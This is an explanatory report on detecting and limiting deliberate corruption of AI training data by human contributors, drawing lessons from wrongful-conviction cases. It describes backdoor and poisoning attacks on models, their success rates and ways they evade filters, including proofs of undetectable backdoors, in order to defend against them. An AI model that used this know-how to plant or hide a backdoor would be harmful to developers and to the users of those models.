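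Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). They cited concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence. The Commission had not announced an outcome by early December. Prosecutors decided in January 2026 not to charge her with further offences. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Decision not to charge Lucy Letby with further offences upheld* says an independent prosecutor later confirmed that decision.

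### Hiding whose work it is

A developer that investigates a flagged contributor will probably ask reviewers to reread the person's past labels, meaning their choices and ratings. This carries the same risk as asking experts to pick out suspicious deaths. Suppose that reviewers reread 200 of a nurse's labels and 200 by other people who did the same tasks, and that an unbiased reviewer would call 10% of each set, or 20 labels, suspicious. If the reviewers know whose labels they are reading and call them suspicious at the rates in the hospital example, the counts become 30 for the nurse and 10 for the others. Her work is no different from theirs, but chance would give her at least 30 of the 40 suspicious labels only about once in 1,500 times.

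Green and colleagues report that warning people about such biases is not enough to prevent them, and neither is telling people to be impartial. Their main remedy is blinding, which means withholding information that an expert doesn't need. A lead investigator knows the whole case and gives each specialist only the information needed to answer that specialist's question. For example, a toxicologist testing a blood sample should know how it was collected, but not whether the suspect had access to the patient.

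Preference comparisons are easy to blind. One person who knows about the flag can mix the nurse's comparisons with other people's, remove the names, and pass them to reviewers who don't know that anyone is under suspicion. The reviewers should pick the better answer themselves, without seeing what the contributor chose. The developer can then count how often the nurse disagreed with them and how often the others did. This is fairer than asking whether a choice looks suspicious, because nobody has to guess at a motive. The reviewers need the instructions that were in force when the contributor did the work. Otherwise, a choice may count as a disagreement only because the rules have changed since.

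Demonstrations are harder to blind, because a reviewer may recognise a person's style or notice that many of the examples come from one writer. Giving each reviewer only a few of the person's demonstrations, among many by others, would help.

Green and colleagues say that American forensic pathologists have strongly opposed blinding, or working without context, in their routine work. The pathologists argue that the circumstances of a death are always potentially relevant and that only a pathologist can judge which ones matter. This objection has some force when the pathologist is filling in a death certificate. But a criminal court will consider the circumstances separately, so if the expert's opinion already takes them into account, the court will count them twice.

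The same can happen to a contributor. Suppose a payment from a competitor has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of sabotage, and an unbiased reading of the nurse's labels has a ratio of 3. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 60. A reviewer who knows about the payment may read the same labels more harshly and report a ratio of 10. The combined ratio then rises to 200 without any new evidence.

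Blinding corrects only the reviewers' judgement. In the first hospital example, blinded experts would still have found twice as many suspicious deaths after the nurse arrived, because deaths had doubled. Hiding a contributor's name likewise doesn't correct for the harder questions she received.

### Deciding what to count before looking

The developer should write down what counts as a serious error, and which dates and subjects it will examine, before anyone opens the nurse's record. If it decides afterwards, it can easily choose criteria that single out her mistakes. A review that starts in the week of her first bad rating and covers only the drug she was wrong about will make her error rate look high, even if she was careful the rest of the time.

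The same limits must then apply to everyone, so the evidence must include other contributors' errors and a fair sample of the nurse's labels that nobody complained about. Much of the dispute over the Letby chart is about events that prosecutors left out.

A case-control study is medicine's standard way to make a fair comparison quickly. Researchers match each case of harm with several similar cases in which nothing went wrong, and look for differences. Green and colleagues give an example from 1993, when doctors at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool noticed that five children with cystic fibrosis had needed surgery for a blocked intestine within three months. The doctors pointed out that all five had switched to high-strength enzyme capsules 12 to 15 months earlier. People could otherwise have blamed the hospital.

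A study then compared 14 affected children with 56 other patients. Treatment in Liverpool was associated with about twice the risk, a difference that would be statistically significant on its own but was no longer so once researchers allowed for the capsules. Investigators who had looked only for a bad hospital could have blamed the one in Liverpool.

A developer could match each serious error with four correct labels from the same kind of task and the same week. It could then check whether the errors share something besides the contributor, such as an unclear instruction, a fault in the rating software or a particular reviewer.

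This works only if someone thinks of the innocent explanations, so investigators should list them before looking for evidence against anyone. Otherwise they may treat sabotage and coincidence as the only possibilities, and evidence against coincidence will seem to prove sabotage. Green and colleagues mention a ward for newborn babies in England where rising deaths had aroused suspicion. A statistician identified the date the rise began, and a doctor recognised it as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. If a contributor's errors suddenly increase, the developer should check what else changed that week.

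The suspect may not be able to suggest the right explanation. The judges in de Berk's trial asked her why so many patients had died on her shifts, and she could give no answer that helped her. A contributor sees only her own tasks, so she can't know that her colleagues received easier ones.

The people who run the project know more, but they may have a reason to prefer an explanation that blames one contributor to one that involves their own instructions. Green and colleagues therefore recommend that a panel of experts, independent of both the suspect and the employer, guide the investigation. Even bodies that exist to correct injustice can struggle with independence. The Justice Gap's *CCRC head of investigations to step down from Letby review* reports that the head of investigations at the Criminal Cases Review Commission left the review in March 2026 because he had publicly praised the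 detective who led the original investigation. A developer could ask staff from an unrelated project to choose the comparison group and check the list of explanations, and ask an outside specialist to judge disputed medical answers.

A statistician should join before the review begins, because later analysis can't recover events that nobody recorded or undo a biased selection. Green and colleagues want someone with doctoral training, experience of medical data and knowledge of past mistakes in such cases. They warn that people who have taken only a few courses may know how to calculate a p-value but not how to allow for everything else that affects the result. For a review of labels, the statistician would instead need experience with data from many raters who disagree and receive different tasks. The statistician can work out beforehand how many labels the reviewers need to read and whether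 the comparison group is large enough.

The statistician should report how large a difference is as well as how unlikely it is to arise by chance. Suppose again that honest contributors disagree with a reference answer 27% of the time, and that the nurse disagrees 28% of the time over 20,000 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a rate that high less than once in 1,000 times. But the difference is only one extra disagreement per hundred comparisons, which is small enough for overdispersion to explain.

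## Can corrupted data be found and traced back to a person?

Reviewers who start with a suspect will find it hard to judge that person's labels fairly. A developer can instead start with the training data or the finished model, before anyone is suspected. It can search the data for odd-looking items, or trace a fault in the model to the items that caused it. Either method produces a list of items, and the developer then has to find out who supplied them.

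### Items that stand out inside a model

A corrupted item may look ordinary to a reader but differ from other items in how a model processes it. A neural network turns each item into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and items that it processes in similar ways have similar lists. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used these lists to find backdoors in image classifiers. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one category of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training photographs in each of ten categories. The resulting model classified ordinary photographs as well as one trained without the added images, but in their main experiments it put between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images into the wrong category.

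Their method for finding the corrupted images works like this:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any corrupted items.
2. Collect the representations of all the items in one category.
3. Subtract the category's average representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each item by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the items with the highest scores, repeat for the other categories, and train a new model from scratch.

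If R is an item's representation, R̄ is the average and v is the direction of greatest variation, then

score = ((R − R̄) · v)²

Suppose that 5% of a category is corrupted, that clean items have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the corrupted group lies 12 units away. The corrupted group adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 6.8 to the existing variance of 1 along the line between the groups. That line becomes the direction of greatest variation, so the program can find it without anyone specifying it in advance. Clean items score about 1.4 on average and corrupted ones about 130.

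With only 0.5% corrupted, the group adds just 0.7. If honest items vary more than that in some other direction, perhaps because a few are about medicine, the program will find that direction instead and remove honest work on the rarer subject.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

(distance between the groups)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the corrupted share and σ is the largest standard deviation within either group. At 5%, the groups have to be 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.5%, 35. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

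In 9 of the 16 main experiments, the method removed every corrupted image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, marked images fooled the new model at most one percentage point more often than they fooled a model trained on clean data. The method still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied category.

However, the method also removes many clean images. It doesn't know which category the attacker chose, so from every category it removes one and a half times as many images as the developer thinks are corrupted. With 250 corrupted images, it would remove 375 from each category, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. A developer can probably do without 7% of its clean images. But if each image carried its contributor's name, at least 93% of the names on the list of removed images would be there because of a clean image.

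Less obvious corruption is harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them corrupted, and specified which category to search. In most tests, every image the method flagged was clean, because the corrupted and clean representations hardly differed. Corruption can also work when it makes up a smaller share of the data than Tran and colleagues tested. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that read program code, attacks always succeeded even with 1% of the data corrupted.

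Clustering relies on a similar idea. A marked image and an honest photograph of a bird may both get the label "bird", but for different reasons, so their representations may form separate groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) shortens the representations and splits each category in two, putting every item in the group whose average is nearer. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that this produces two groups whether or not anyone has corrupted the data. In a set of demonstrations, for example, the two groups could simply be medical and non-medical questions. The developer therefore has to judge whether the groups are suspiciously far apart. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that, by this measure, many clean sets looked more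 suspicious than contaminated ones, although the backdoors it studied were weaknesses in ordinary models, which nobody had planted.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive data filtering, even in tests where the defenders knew exactly which attack they faced.

### Comparisons in which only the choice is wrong

Preference comparisons are a harder case, because a reversed comparison contains the same question and the same two answers as an honest one. The developer could list the choices where a reward model scores the rejected answer higher, but honest people make many such choices. Suppose a saboteur has reversed 1% of the choices, and the list includes 27% of honest choices and 73% of reversed ones. Fewer than 3% of the choices on the list would be sabotage.

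*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors of this kind on preference data for image generators. When the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of corrupted ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.7, so a flag would be weak evidence that a pair was corrupt.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked more closely at what a reward model responds to. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the reward model's internal numbers in terms of 16,384 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to something a person can name, such as refusing a harmful request.

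To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared each one's total activity in the chosen answers (h⁺) with its activity in the rejected answers (h⁻):

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average activity of all the features and keeps rarely active ones from getting extreme values. A feature with a positive s is more active in the answers people chose. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated how relevant the leading features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. To score each comparison, they subtracted "unsafe" activity from "safe" activity in each answer, then subtracted the rejected answer's result from the chosen answer's. A low score suggests that the contributor picked the less safe answer.

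When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retrained, the smaller model's score on a safety test rose from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0 and 94.3, so the low-scoring comparisons were worse training material than average. Removing 10% helped less than removing 4%, perhaps because it also discarded unusual but informative cases. We can't tell from the improvement how many of the low-scoring comparisons had the wrong label, and Shi and colleagues did not test how many deliberately reversed choices could be found using the scores.

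Feature names can also mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harm, but it was more active in the chosen answers, so the formula counts it as a sign of safety. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals. The scores measure only safety, so they would probably miss a contributor who quietly favoured one company's products.

### From a fault back to its causes

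Suppose testers find that a model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The exact way to measure one item's responsibility is to train the model again without that item. For 100,000 items this would take 100,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead. Each item pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training, and testers can calculate which direction would make the fault worse. If the two roughly agree, the item probably contributed. The usual estimate, called an influence function, is

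influence ≈ a · H⁻¹ · b

where a is the direction that worsens the fault, b is the push from the item, and H describes how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied such estimates to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. In one test they reversed 6.6% of the choices in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour flattery. On the index the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where guessing gives 0.5, the estimates scored 0.80 at detecting the reversed choices in the length test and 0.71 in the flattery test. Other methods scored about 0.6.

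They also searched the original dataset, without planting anything. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious choices wrong, 38 right and 15 debatable, compared with 13 wrong among 100 random choices. Such a list would save a developer a lot of time when looking for bad labels, but more than half of its entries are not clear errors, and the errors are probably honest mistakes.

The estimates need some trusted examples of what the model should prefer. About 50 were enough if they resembled the training data, but the index fell to 0.62 when Min and colleagues took them from another dataset. The computing time is modest for a model of this size. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11 hours, and each new question then took about a minute and a half. Software is also getting faster, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports an average 3.2-fold speed-up over the best earlier tools. However, the approximation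 may become less accurate as models grow, and the exact calculation requires too much computation to run as a check.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by a company that studies the insides of models, uses representations instead. After DPO on about 378,000 comparisons, the open model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire measured how the representation of the new, compliant answers differed from that of the earlier refusals, then looked for comparisons in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one in the same way. Retraining without the 30,000 closest matches cut the harmful answers by 63%, and retraining with their labels reversed cut them by 78%. The search cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on influence estimates and $500 for having a language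 model read everything.

The answers in that dataset came from 20 different AI models, so Goodfire could also trace the fault to the models that produced it. Removing the data from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%. This is the closest published result to tracing a fault to particular contributors, but it didn't involve a saboteur. The four models were presumably just more willing to comply.

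Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success. They fine-tuned a later OLMo model on 25,000 demonstrations and tried to remove seven habits, including its heavy use of bold type and its tendency to tell users their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% or 25% of demonstrations that seemed most responsible did no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the demonstrations mentioned feelings being valid, yet the model kept saying it. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned them and that almost any training as an assistant would bring them out.

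The researchers' methods did work on data they had deliberately corrupted. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Each method then selected 6,000 items to remove.

| Method | Bad items removed (of 6,000) | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
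| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparing representations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on representations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reads each item | 5,837 | 0% |

This test was easy because half the data were bad and a reader can recognise reckless financial advice. Researchers rely on planted faults because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) observes, real datasets don't come with a list of the items that caused the trouble.

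The two OLMo studies agree more than they first appear to. Refusal was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could reduce by removing data, and the fault Goodfire studied was also a change in what the model refuses. A fault seems to be traceable when the model learned it from a limited set of items, which may well be true of a backdoor or a false belief about one drug. General degradation doesn't come from a limited set of items, so a contributor who made a model slightly worse at everything would be very hard to find this way.

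Influence estimates can fail even when the cause is concentrated. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from rewards for answers it had written itself. The estimates seemed to find the responsible training steps about four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by how much they changed the model, without considering the habit, did as well or better in two of three runs. At picking out individual answers, one method scored 0.62 on the same index, then 0.53 on a fresh batch of answers from the same model. A developer that ran the method once could easily have blamed the wrong answers with confidence.

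A newer approach predicts, before training starts, which behaviours the data will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that such predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned from DPO. The developer can then inspect the comparisons behind any unwanted behaviour before training on them.

### Faults that testing may never show

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can trace it. If the cue that triggers a backdoor appears in one test question in a billion, a test of a million questions has a 0.1% chance of including it.

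In 2022, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. The altered model behaves differently only if the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and only the attacker can produce one. Finding such an input by testing would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing time. For certain simple kinds of model, they also proved that even a tester who inspects every parameter could not detect a backdoor, if a particular mathematical problem is also hard to solve.

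These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training. A contributor supplies only examples, and the model would have to learn the backdoor from them during the developer's own training, so the proofs don't show that a contributor could plant this kind of backdoor. They do show that passing tests can't guarantee, in general, that a model has no backdoor. The proofs concern only the finished model, so a developer that kept the training data can still search it.

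### Retraining without one person's work

The most direct way to test whether a contributor's data caused a fault is to retrain the model without any of it and check whether the fault disappears. In an earlier experiment by Nautiyal with a very similar set-up, removing the data that caused a planted habit reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other items made no difference. The second removal is an essential control because any model may change a little when it has less to learn from. For a specialist, the control should remove other work of the same kind, because taking out a pharmacist's answers will change what a model says about drugs even if every answer was honest.

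Retraining the model without each contributor's data in turn takes too long to be a way of screening everyone. If one training run takes an hour, testing 10,000 contributors one by one takes 417 days on a single machine, and training a large model takes far longer than an hour. A developer could save time by leaving out half the contributors, then half of whichever group seems responsible, and so on. That would isolate one person among 10,000 in 14 rounds, but only if exactly one person was responsible and every run produced a clear result.

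Training runs often give unclear results. Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, and the planted habit appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses. If the developer removes one person's work and the habit falls from 70% to 40%, the difference may be due to chance, so each test needs several runs with the person's work and several without.

Leaving out one person also fails if two people's work has the same effect. Suppose a fault appears whenever the data include either of two pharmacists' answers. Removing one pharmacist changes nothing, so each seems blameless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, averages the effect of adding a person over every order in which the contributors could be added. Here, whichever pharmacist is added first causes the fault, and each is first in half the orders, so each receives half the blame. But *A Human-Centric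 Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the calculation requires repeated retraining. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups to retrain on, and twenty can form more than a million.

Retraining can establish that a person's work caused a fault, which most statistics in this field cannot do, but it provides no more evidence of intent than the ratings themselves.

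### Adding up the scores

Since retraining is so expensive, a developer will probably use it only on a few people, after adding up the estimated influence of each contributor's items. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, developed a way to do this for organisations that train a shared model without showing one another their data. Averaging all of a contributor's item scores would hide someone who corrupted only one item in a thousand, so they average only the k highest:

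contributor's score = (sum of the k highest item scores) / k

In most of their image experiments, k was 32. They set the threshold for flagging a contributor so that about 0.1% of innocent contributors would cross it. When one of ten contributors was guilty and the backdoor was obvious, UTrace identified the guilty one 99.8% of the time. When four were guilty, it identified 95% of them. Against a subtler attack, it identified a lone guilty contributor only 35% of the time, and almost none when four were guilty. An alternative method, which approximately removes the influence of each contributor's data from the finished model, did better against that attack but worse against several others.

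These experiments used classifiers of images, film reviews and malicious software, with 10 or 20 contributors. With 10,000 contributors, a method with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag ten innocent people for each fault the developer investigated. Rose and colleagues also spread the data almost evenly among contributors, so their results don't show what happens when one person does ten times as much work as another.

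An innocent person can easily rank as the top suspect because they contributed a lot of data or worked on the same subject as the fault. Honest items on that subject tend to score higher because it is hard to tell the source of a model's answer from something that resembles it. *DataDignity* (2026) tested this on difficult cases, and its best method listed the true source among its top ten candidates only 52% of the time.

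Suppose a model gives bad advice about a drug. Honest medical items have an average influence score of 0.1, and other honest items average 0. A saboteur has corrupted 20 medical items, which score 2 each.

| Contributor | Items | Medical items | Total score | Average score | Total expected from the work assigned | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.050 | 250 | 0 |
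| Pharmacist | 200 | 200 | 20 | 0.100 | 20 | 0 |
| Saboteur | 500 | 100 | 48 | 0.096 | 10 | 38 |

The nurse has the highest total because she did the most work, and the pharmacist has the highest average because all her work was medical. The saboteur stands out only when we compare each person's results with what their tasks would normally produce. A fair count of errors needs the same correction when some people get harder questions.

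Averaging the highest scores doesn't solve the volume problem either, because someone who does more work has more chances to produce an extreme item. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the top 32 of 5,000 average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the top 32 of 500. The developer should therefore compare equal numbers of items of the same type. It can also shuffle the contributors' names among similar items a few thousand times to see how large an excess arises by luck. Shuffling doesn't allow for overdispersion, though, so someone with an unusual but sincere opinion about the drug may still stand out.

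### The records that tracing needs

None of this works if the developer can't connect an item with the person who supplied it. Developers can sometimes trace a fault to a whole dataset. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as fact. Tracing a fault to a person requires a record of who supplied each item, made when the person does the work.

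The record should include the full text the contributor saw, the order of the answers, the choice, the time, the version of the instructions, and a code for the contributor. Keeping less than the full text can limit an investigation. In Nautiyal's project, the training logs kept only short digital fingerprints of the model's answers, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers for part of the analysis instead of examining the ones that had trained the model.

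*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions may affect people's judgements, so they belong in the record too. If a contributor's strange choices all came in the tenth hour of a shift, tiredness is a better first guess than malice. People who work the same long shifts may also drift in the same direction, which could look like a conspiracy to investigators who don't know their hours.

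The developer also needs a record of the training, including which items went into each run and how often. Influence methods such as UTrace use copies of the model saved at intervals, and the developer has to decide when to save them before knowing what fault to look for. If the model learned the fault between two copies saved far apart in training, the estimates may miss it. Grading rules need a longer chain of records, because the developer has to trace a bad reward to the rule that produced it and then to whoever wrote the rule.

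Such detailed records could easily be used to monitor workers, so the developer should keep names in a separate file that the people analysing the items can't open. This also keeps the analysis blind. The file will show which account submitted an item, but two people may have shared that account, or a reviewer may have rewritten the answer afterwards. If the log kept only the first author's name, the developer could trace a fault to the right sentence and still blame that author for a reviewer's change.

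## Can training be protected without identifying anyone?

Even a perfect trace leads only to an account, and it doesn't show what the person using it intended. But a developer may not need to know who corrupted its data if it can limit how much any one contributor can change. Such limits apply to everyone, so the developer can use them without accusing anyone. They use up labels or computing time, or reduce accuracy, and they also limit the influence of contributors who are right when everyone else is wrong.

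### Several people per question

The simplest limit is to ask several people the same question and take the majority's answer. Suppose honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, independently of one another. A saboteur on a three-person panel decides the result only when the other two disagree:

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%

On a five-person panel, the other four have to split two against two, which can happen in six ways:

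6 × 0.75² × 0.25² = 21.1%

The table assumes that the saboteur always picks the worse answer.

| Panel size | Saboteur's vote decides | Right verdicts, all honest | Right verdicts, one saboteur | Labels for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 84% | 56% | 300,000 |
| 5 | 21.1% | 90% | 74% | 500,000 |
| 7 | 13.2% | 93% | 83% | 700,000 |

The developer can save labels by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a full panel of three, but an honest panel needs only 2.4 labels on average. Stopping a five-person panel once three people agree cuts its average from five labels to 3.8.

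Much of the protection comes from the extra labels rather than the voting. A saboteur who supplies 1,000 labels decides 1% of the verdicts if each of 100,000 comparisons gets one label, and 0.375% if each gets three. But if the developer used those 300,000 labels on separate comparisons, the saboteur would decide only 0.33% of them. Panels of five are slightly worse than using the same number of labels on separate comparisons, and panels of seven are slightly better. Voting works much better on clear questions. If honest raters are right 90% of the time, the saboteur decides 18% of the three-person panels they sit on and 5% of the five-person panels.

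### Random assignment and caps

Two saboteurs on a three-person panel can always outvote the third member, so contributors should not be able to choose their panels. If ten of 10,000 contributors are working together and the developer assigns tasks at random, fewer than one in 500 three-person panels that include one of them will include another. Random assignment also stops a saboteur from choosing the comparisons that matter most to their aim.

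The developer can also cap the amount of work it accepts from one person. The minimum that Yang and colleagues proved for a simplified form of DPO gives some idea of where to set the cap. In the earlier example, where the honest data pull against the saboteur's target with a strength of 60 and β is 0.1, no attack with fewer than 300 reversed choices can produce exactly the model the saboteur wants. A cap of 250 comparisons would therefore stop anyone from doing it alone. But a saboteur may accept a near miss. If t is the amount of pull that the saboteur is willing to leave uncancelled, the minimum becomes

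(‖g†‖ − t) / 2β

With t = 20, that is 200 reversals, and the cap is too high. Honest training also usually pulls less strongly against a target that resembles the honest model, so a cap can rule out large changes more easily than small ones.

The cap on each person's demonstrations should be a fixed number rather than a share of the dataset, because Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 bad examples could plant a backdoor in datasets of very different sizes. With a cap of 40, a project that needs 10,000 demonstrations has to find at least 250 writers. Even a cap of 40 wouldn't always prevent a backdoor, since 20 bad examples worked with one training setting. Caps are hardest to apply to specialist work, because a project may have only three pharmacists.

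### Learning from people instead of items

Panels and caps reduce the damage but don't guarantee a limit on what remains. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for methods that keep each contributor's data separate. With enough data, such a method can approach the best possible model as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. If the data is put in one pool, as is usual, and an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of it, no method is sure to do this, however much data there is.

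Suppose that N sources supply m items each, that h of the sources are honest, and that the corrupt share is α. If the corrupt sources are fixed in advance, the extra error is at most of the order of

1/√(hm) + α/√m

where the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from learning with limited honest data, and the second is the price of the attack. With 1,000 contributors, 100 items each and one saboteur, the first term is 0.0032 and the second 0.0001. With 100 saboteurs, they are 0.0033 and 0.01. The missing constants make these figures rough, but one saboteur among many clearly costs little. If the corrupt share stays the same, recruiting more contributors doesn't remove the second term. The developer needs more items from each person, which conflicts with a cap.

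To get this guarantee, Konstantinov and colleagues measure the distance between each pair of sources as the largest gap between any candidate model's error on one source and its error on the other. They keep a source only if it is close to at least half of the others. The proof assumes honest sources differ only by chance, and a nurse whose honest ratings are unusual could easily fail the test.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allow for some honest variety. Their example is a phone company that wants to learn which word people mean by a common typing error, while some users supply false data as "corporate sabotage" or a publicity stunt. Honest users' habits may differ from the true pattern by up to η, which is the sum of the differences in probability over all the possible answers. Qiao and Valiant's method recovers the true pattern to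 within a constant multiple of

η + α/√m

They also proved that no method can reliably get closer than 2η + α/√(2m), even with unlimited users.

For example, suppose honest contributors' rates of answering yes to a question are all within one percentage point of the true rate. Their rates of answering no differ by the same amount, so η is 0.02. If 1% of contributors are saboteurs and everyone gives 100 answers, the limit is 0.04 + 0.0007. The 0.04 comes from variation among honest contributors and is more than fifty times the part that comes from sabotage. Overdispersion therefore makes saboteurs hard to detect and also weakens methods that try to work without detecting them.

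One of Qiao and Valiant's two methods examines every possible set of answers, and 30 answers can form more than a billion sets. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) presents a method that avoids this search, runs in a fraction of a second, and worked on simulated data with up to 49% of the batches corrupt. However, the method only estimates how often each answer occurs, which is far simpler than training a language model.

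A developer with a small set of answers that it trusts can do without an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's distance d from the trusted set and choose the weights w that minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The weights add up to 1. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set, the second favours using many sources, and λ sets the balance. Suppose three contributors supply 100 items each and λ is 1. If their distances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, their weights are 44%, 44% and 12%. If the third distance rises to 0.15, the third weight falls to zero.

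In one test, the method learned to classify reviews of 957 Amazon products, using 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Its error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.2% for pooling all the reviews and 30.1% for using the trusted reviews alone. In another test, Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted 50 of 59 sources of animal photographs. Their method clearly beat pooling in 468 of 510 combinations of task and corruption, and was never clearly worse. The classifiers were simple, though, and the corruption was crude, such as blurred images and shuffled labels, whereas a careful saboteur would keep the corrupted data closer to the trusted set.

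### Groups that vote

Another approach is to train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved that this protects individual predictions. A corrupt item can affect only the model trained on its part of the data. In the worst case, that model takes its vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. A result is therefore safe against k corrupted models if

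votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 12 to 8, the lead is 4 and the result is safe against one corrupted model, but two could produce a tie. If they vote 15 to 5, the result is safe against four.

Splitting the training data among several models protects against a person only if all of that person's work goes to the same model. If the developer divides the items at random among 20 models, someone who supplied 100 items will probably reach nearly all of them. *FLCert* (2022) avoids this by assigning contributors to groups according to their user IDs. One contributor can then change only one group's vote, however much work they do, so they can't overturn a lead of more than two votes.

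This is a strong defence against backdoors because the developer doesn't have to know the cue. If one saboteur plants a backdoor in one of 20 models, the other 19 still respond normally when the cue appears, and they outvote the corrupted model if they agree with one another. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this on CIFAR-10, the photograph collection used in the experiments on finding corrupted images.

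| Groups | Accuracy if the attacker can change anything | Changes tolerated | Accuracy if the attacker can change only labels | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | none | 89% | 392 |

The number of changes tolerated is the largest number at which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer. The last two columns are much better because all the models first learned from the full set of images without labels, so only the labels had to be divided. People who choose between ready-made answers can likewise change only the labels, so protection may reduce performance less for preference comparisons than for demonstrations.

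Voting is more complicated with language models because they write one token at a time and each token affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn. They also calculate how many votes an attacker must change to produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 12 models choose a safe token, 6 choose another safe token and 2 choose a harmful one. Moving three votes from the first safe token to the second would tie them, but the harmful token would need five of those votes to tie with the first. The guarantee against a specific harm is therefore stronger than the guarantee against any change.

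The method was tested on Anthropic's preference data, using DPO, 20 groups and three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the first token of the answer was safe against one corrupt item for 86% to 95% of prompts, and against nine corrupt items for 10% to 46%. A run-off vote raised the range for nine items to 42% to 62%. These guarantees are for a number of corrupt items, not people, but if the developer grouped the data by contributor, the same voting margins would protect against the same number of saboteurs.

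Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real backdoor attack, which corrupted 10% of the preference data to make a model mention targets such as Tesla or immigration when a cue appeared. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the group. The corrupt items presumably reached most of the 20 parts, so the formal guarantee can't explain this result. Each model in the group was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so less training may have weakened the backdoor.

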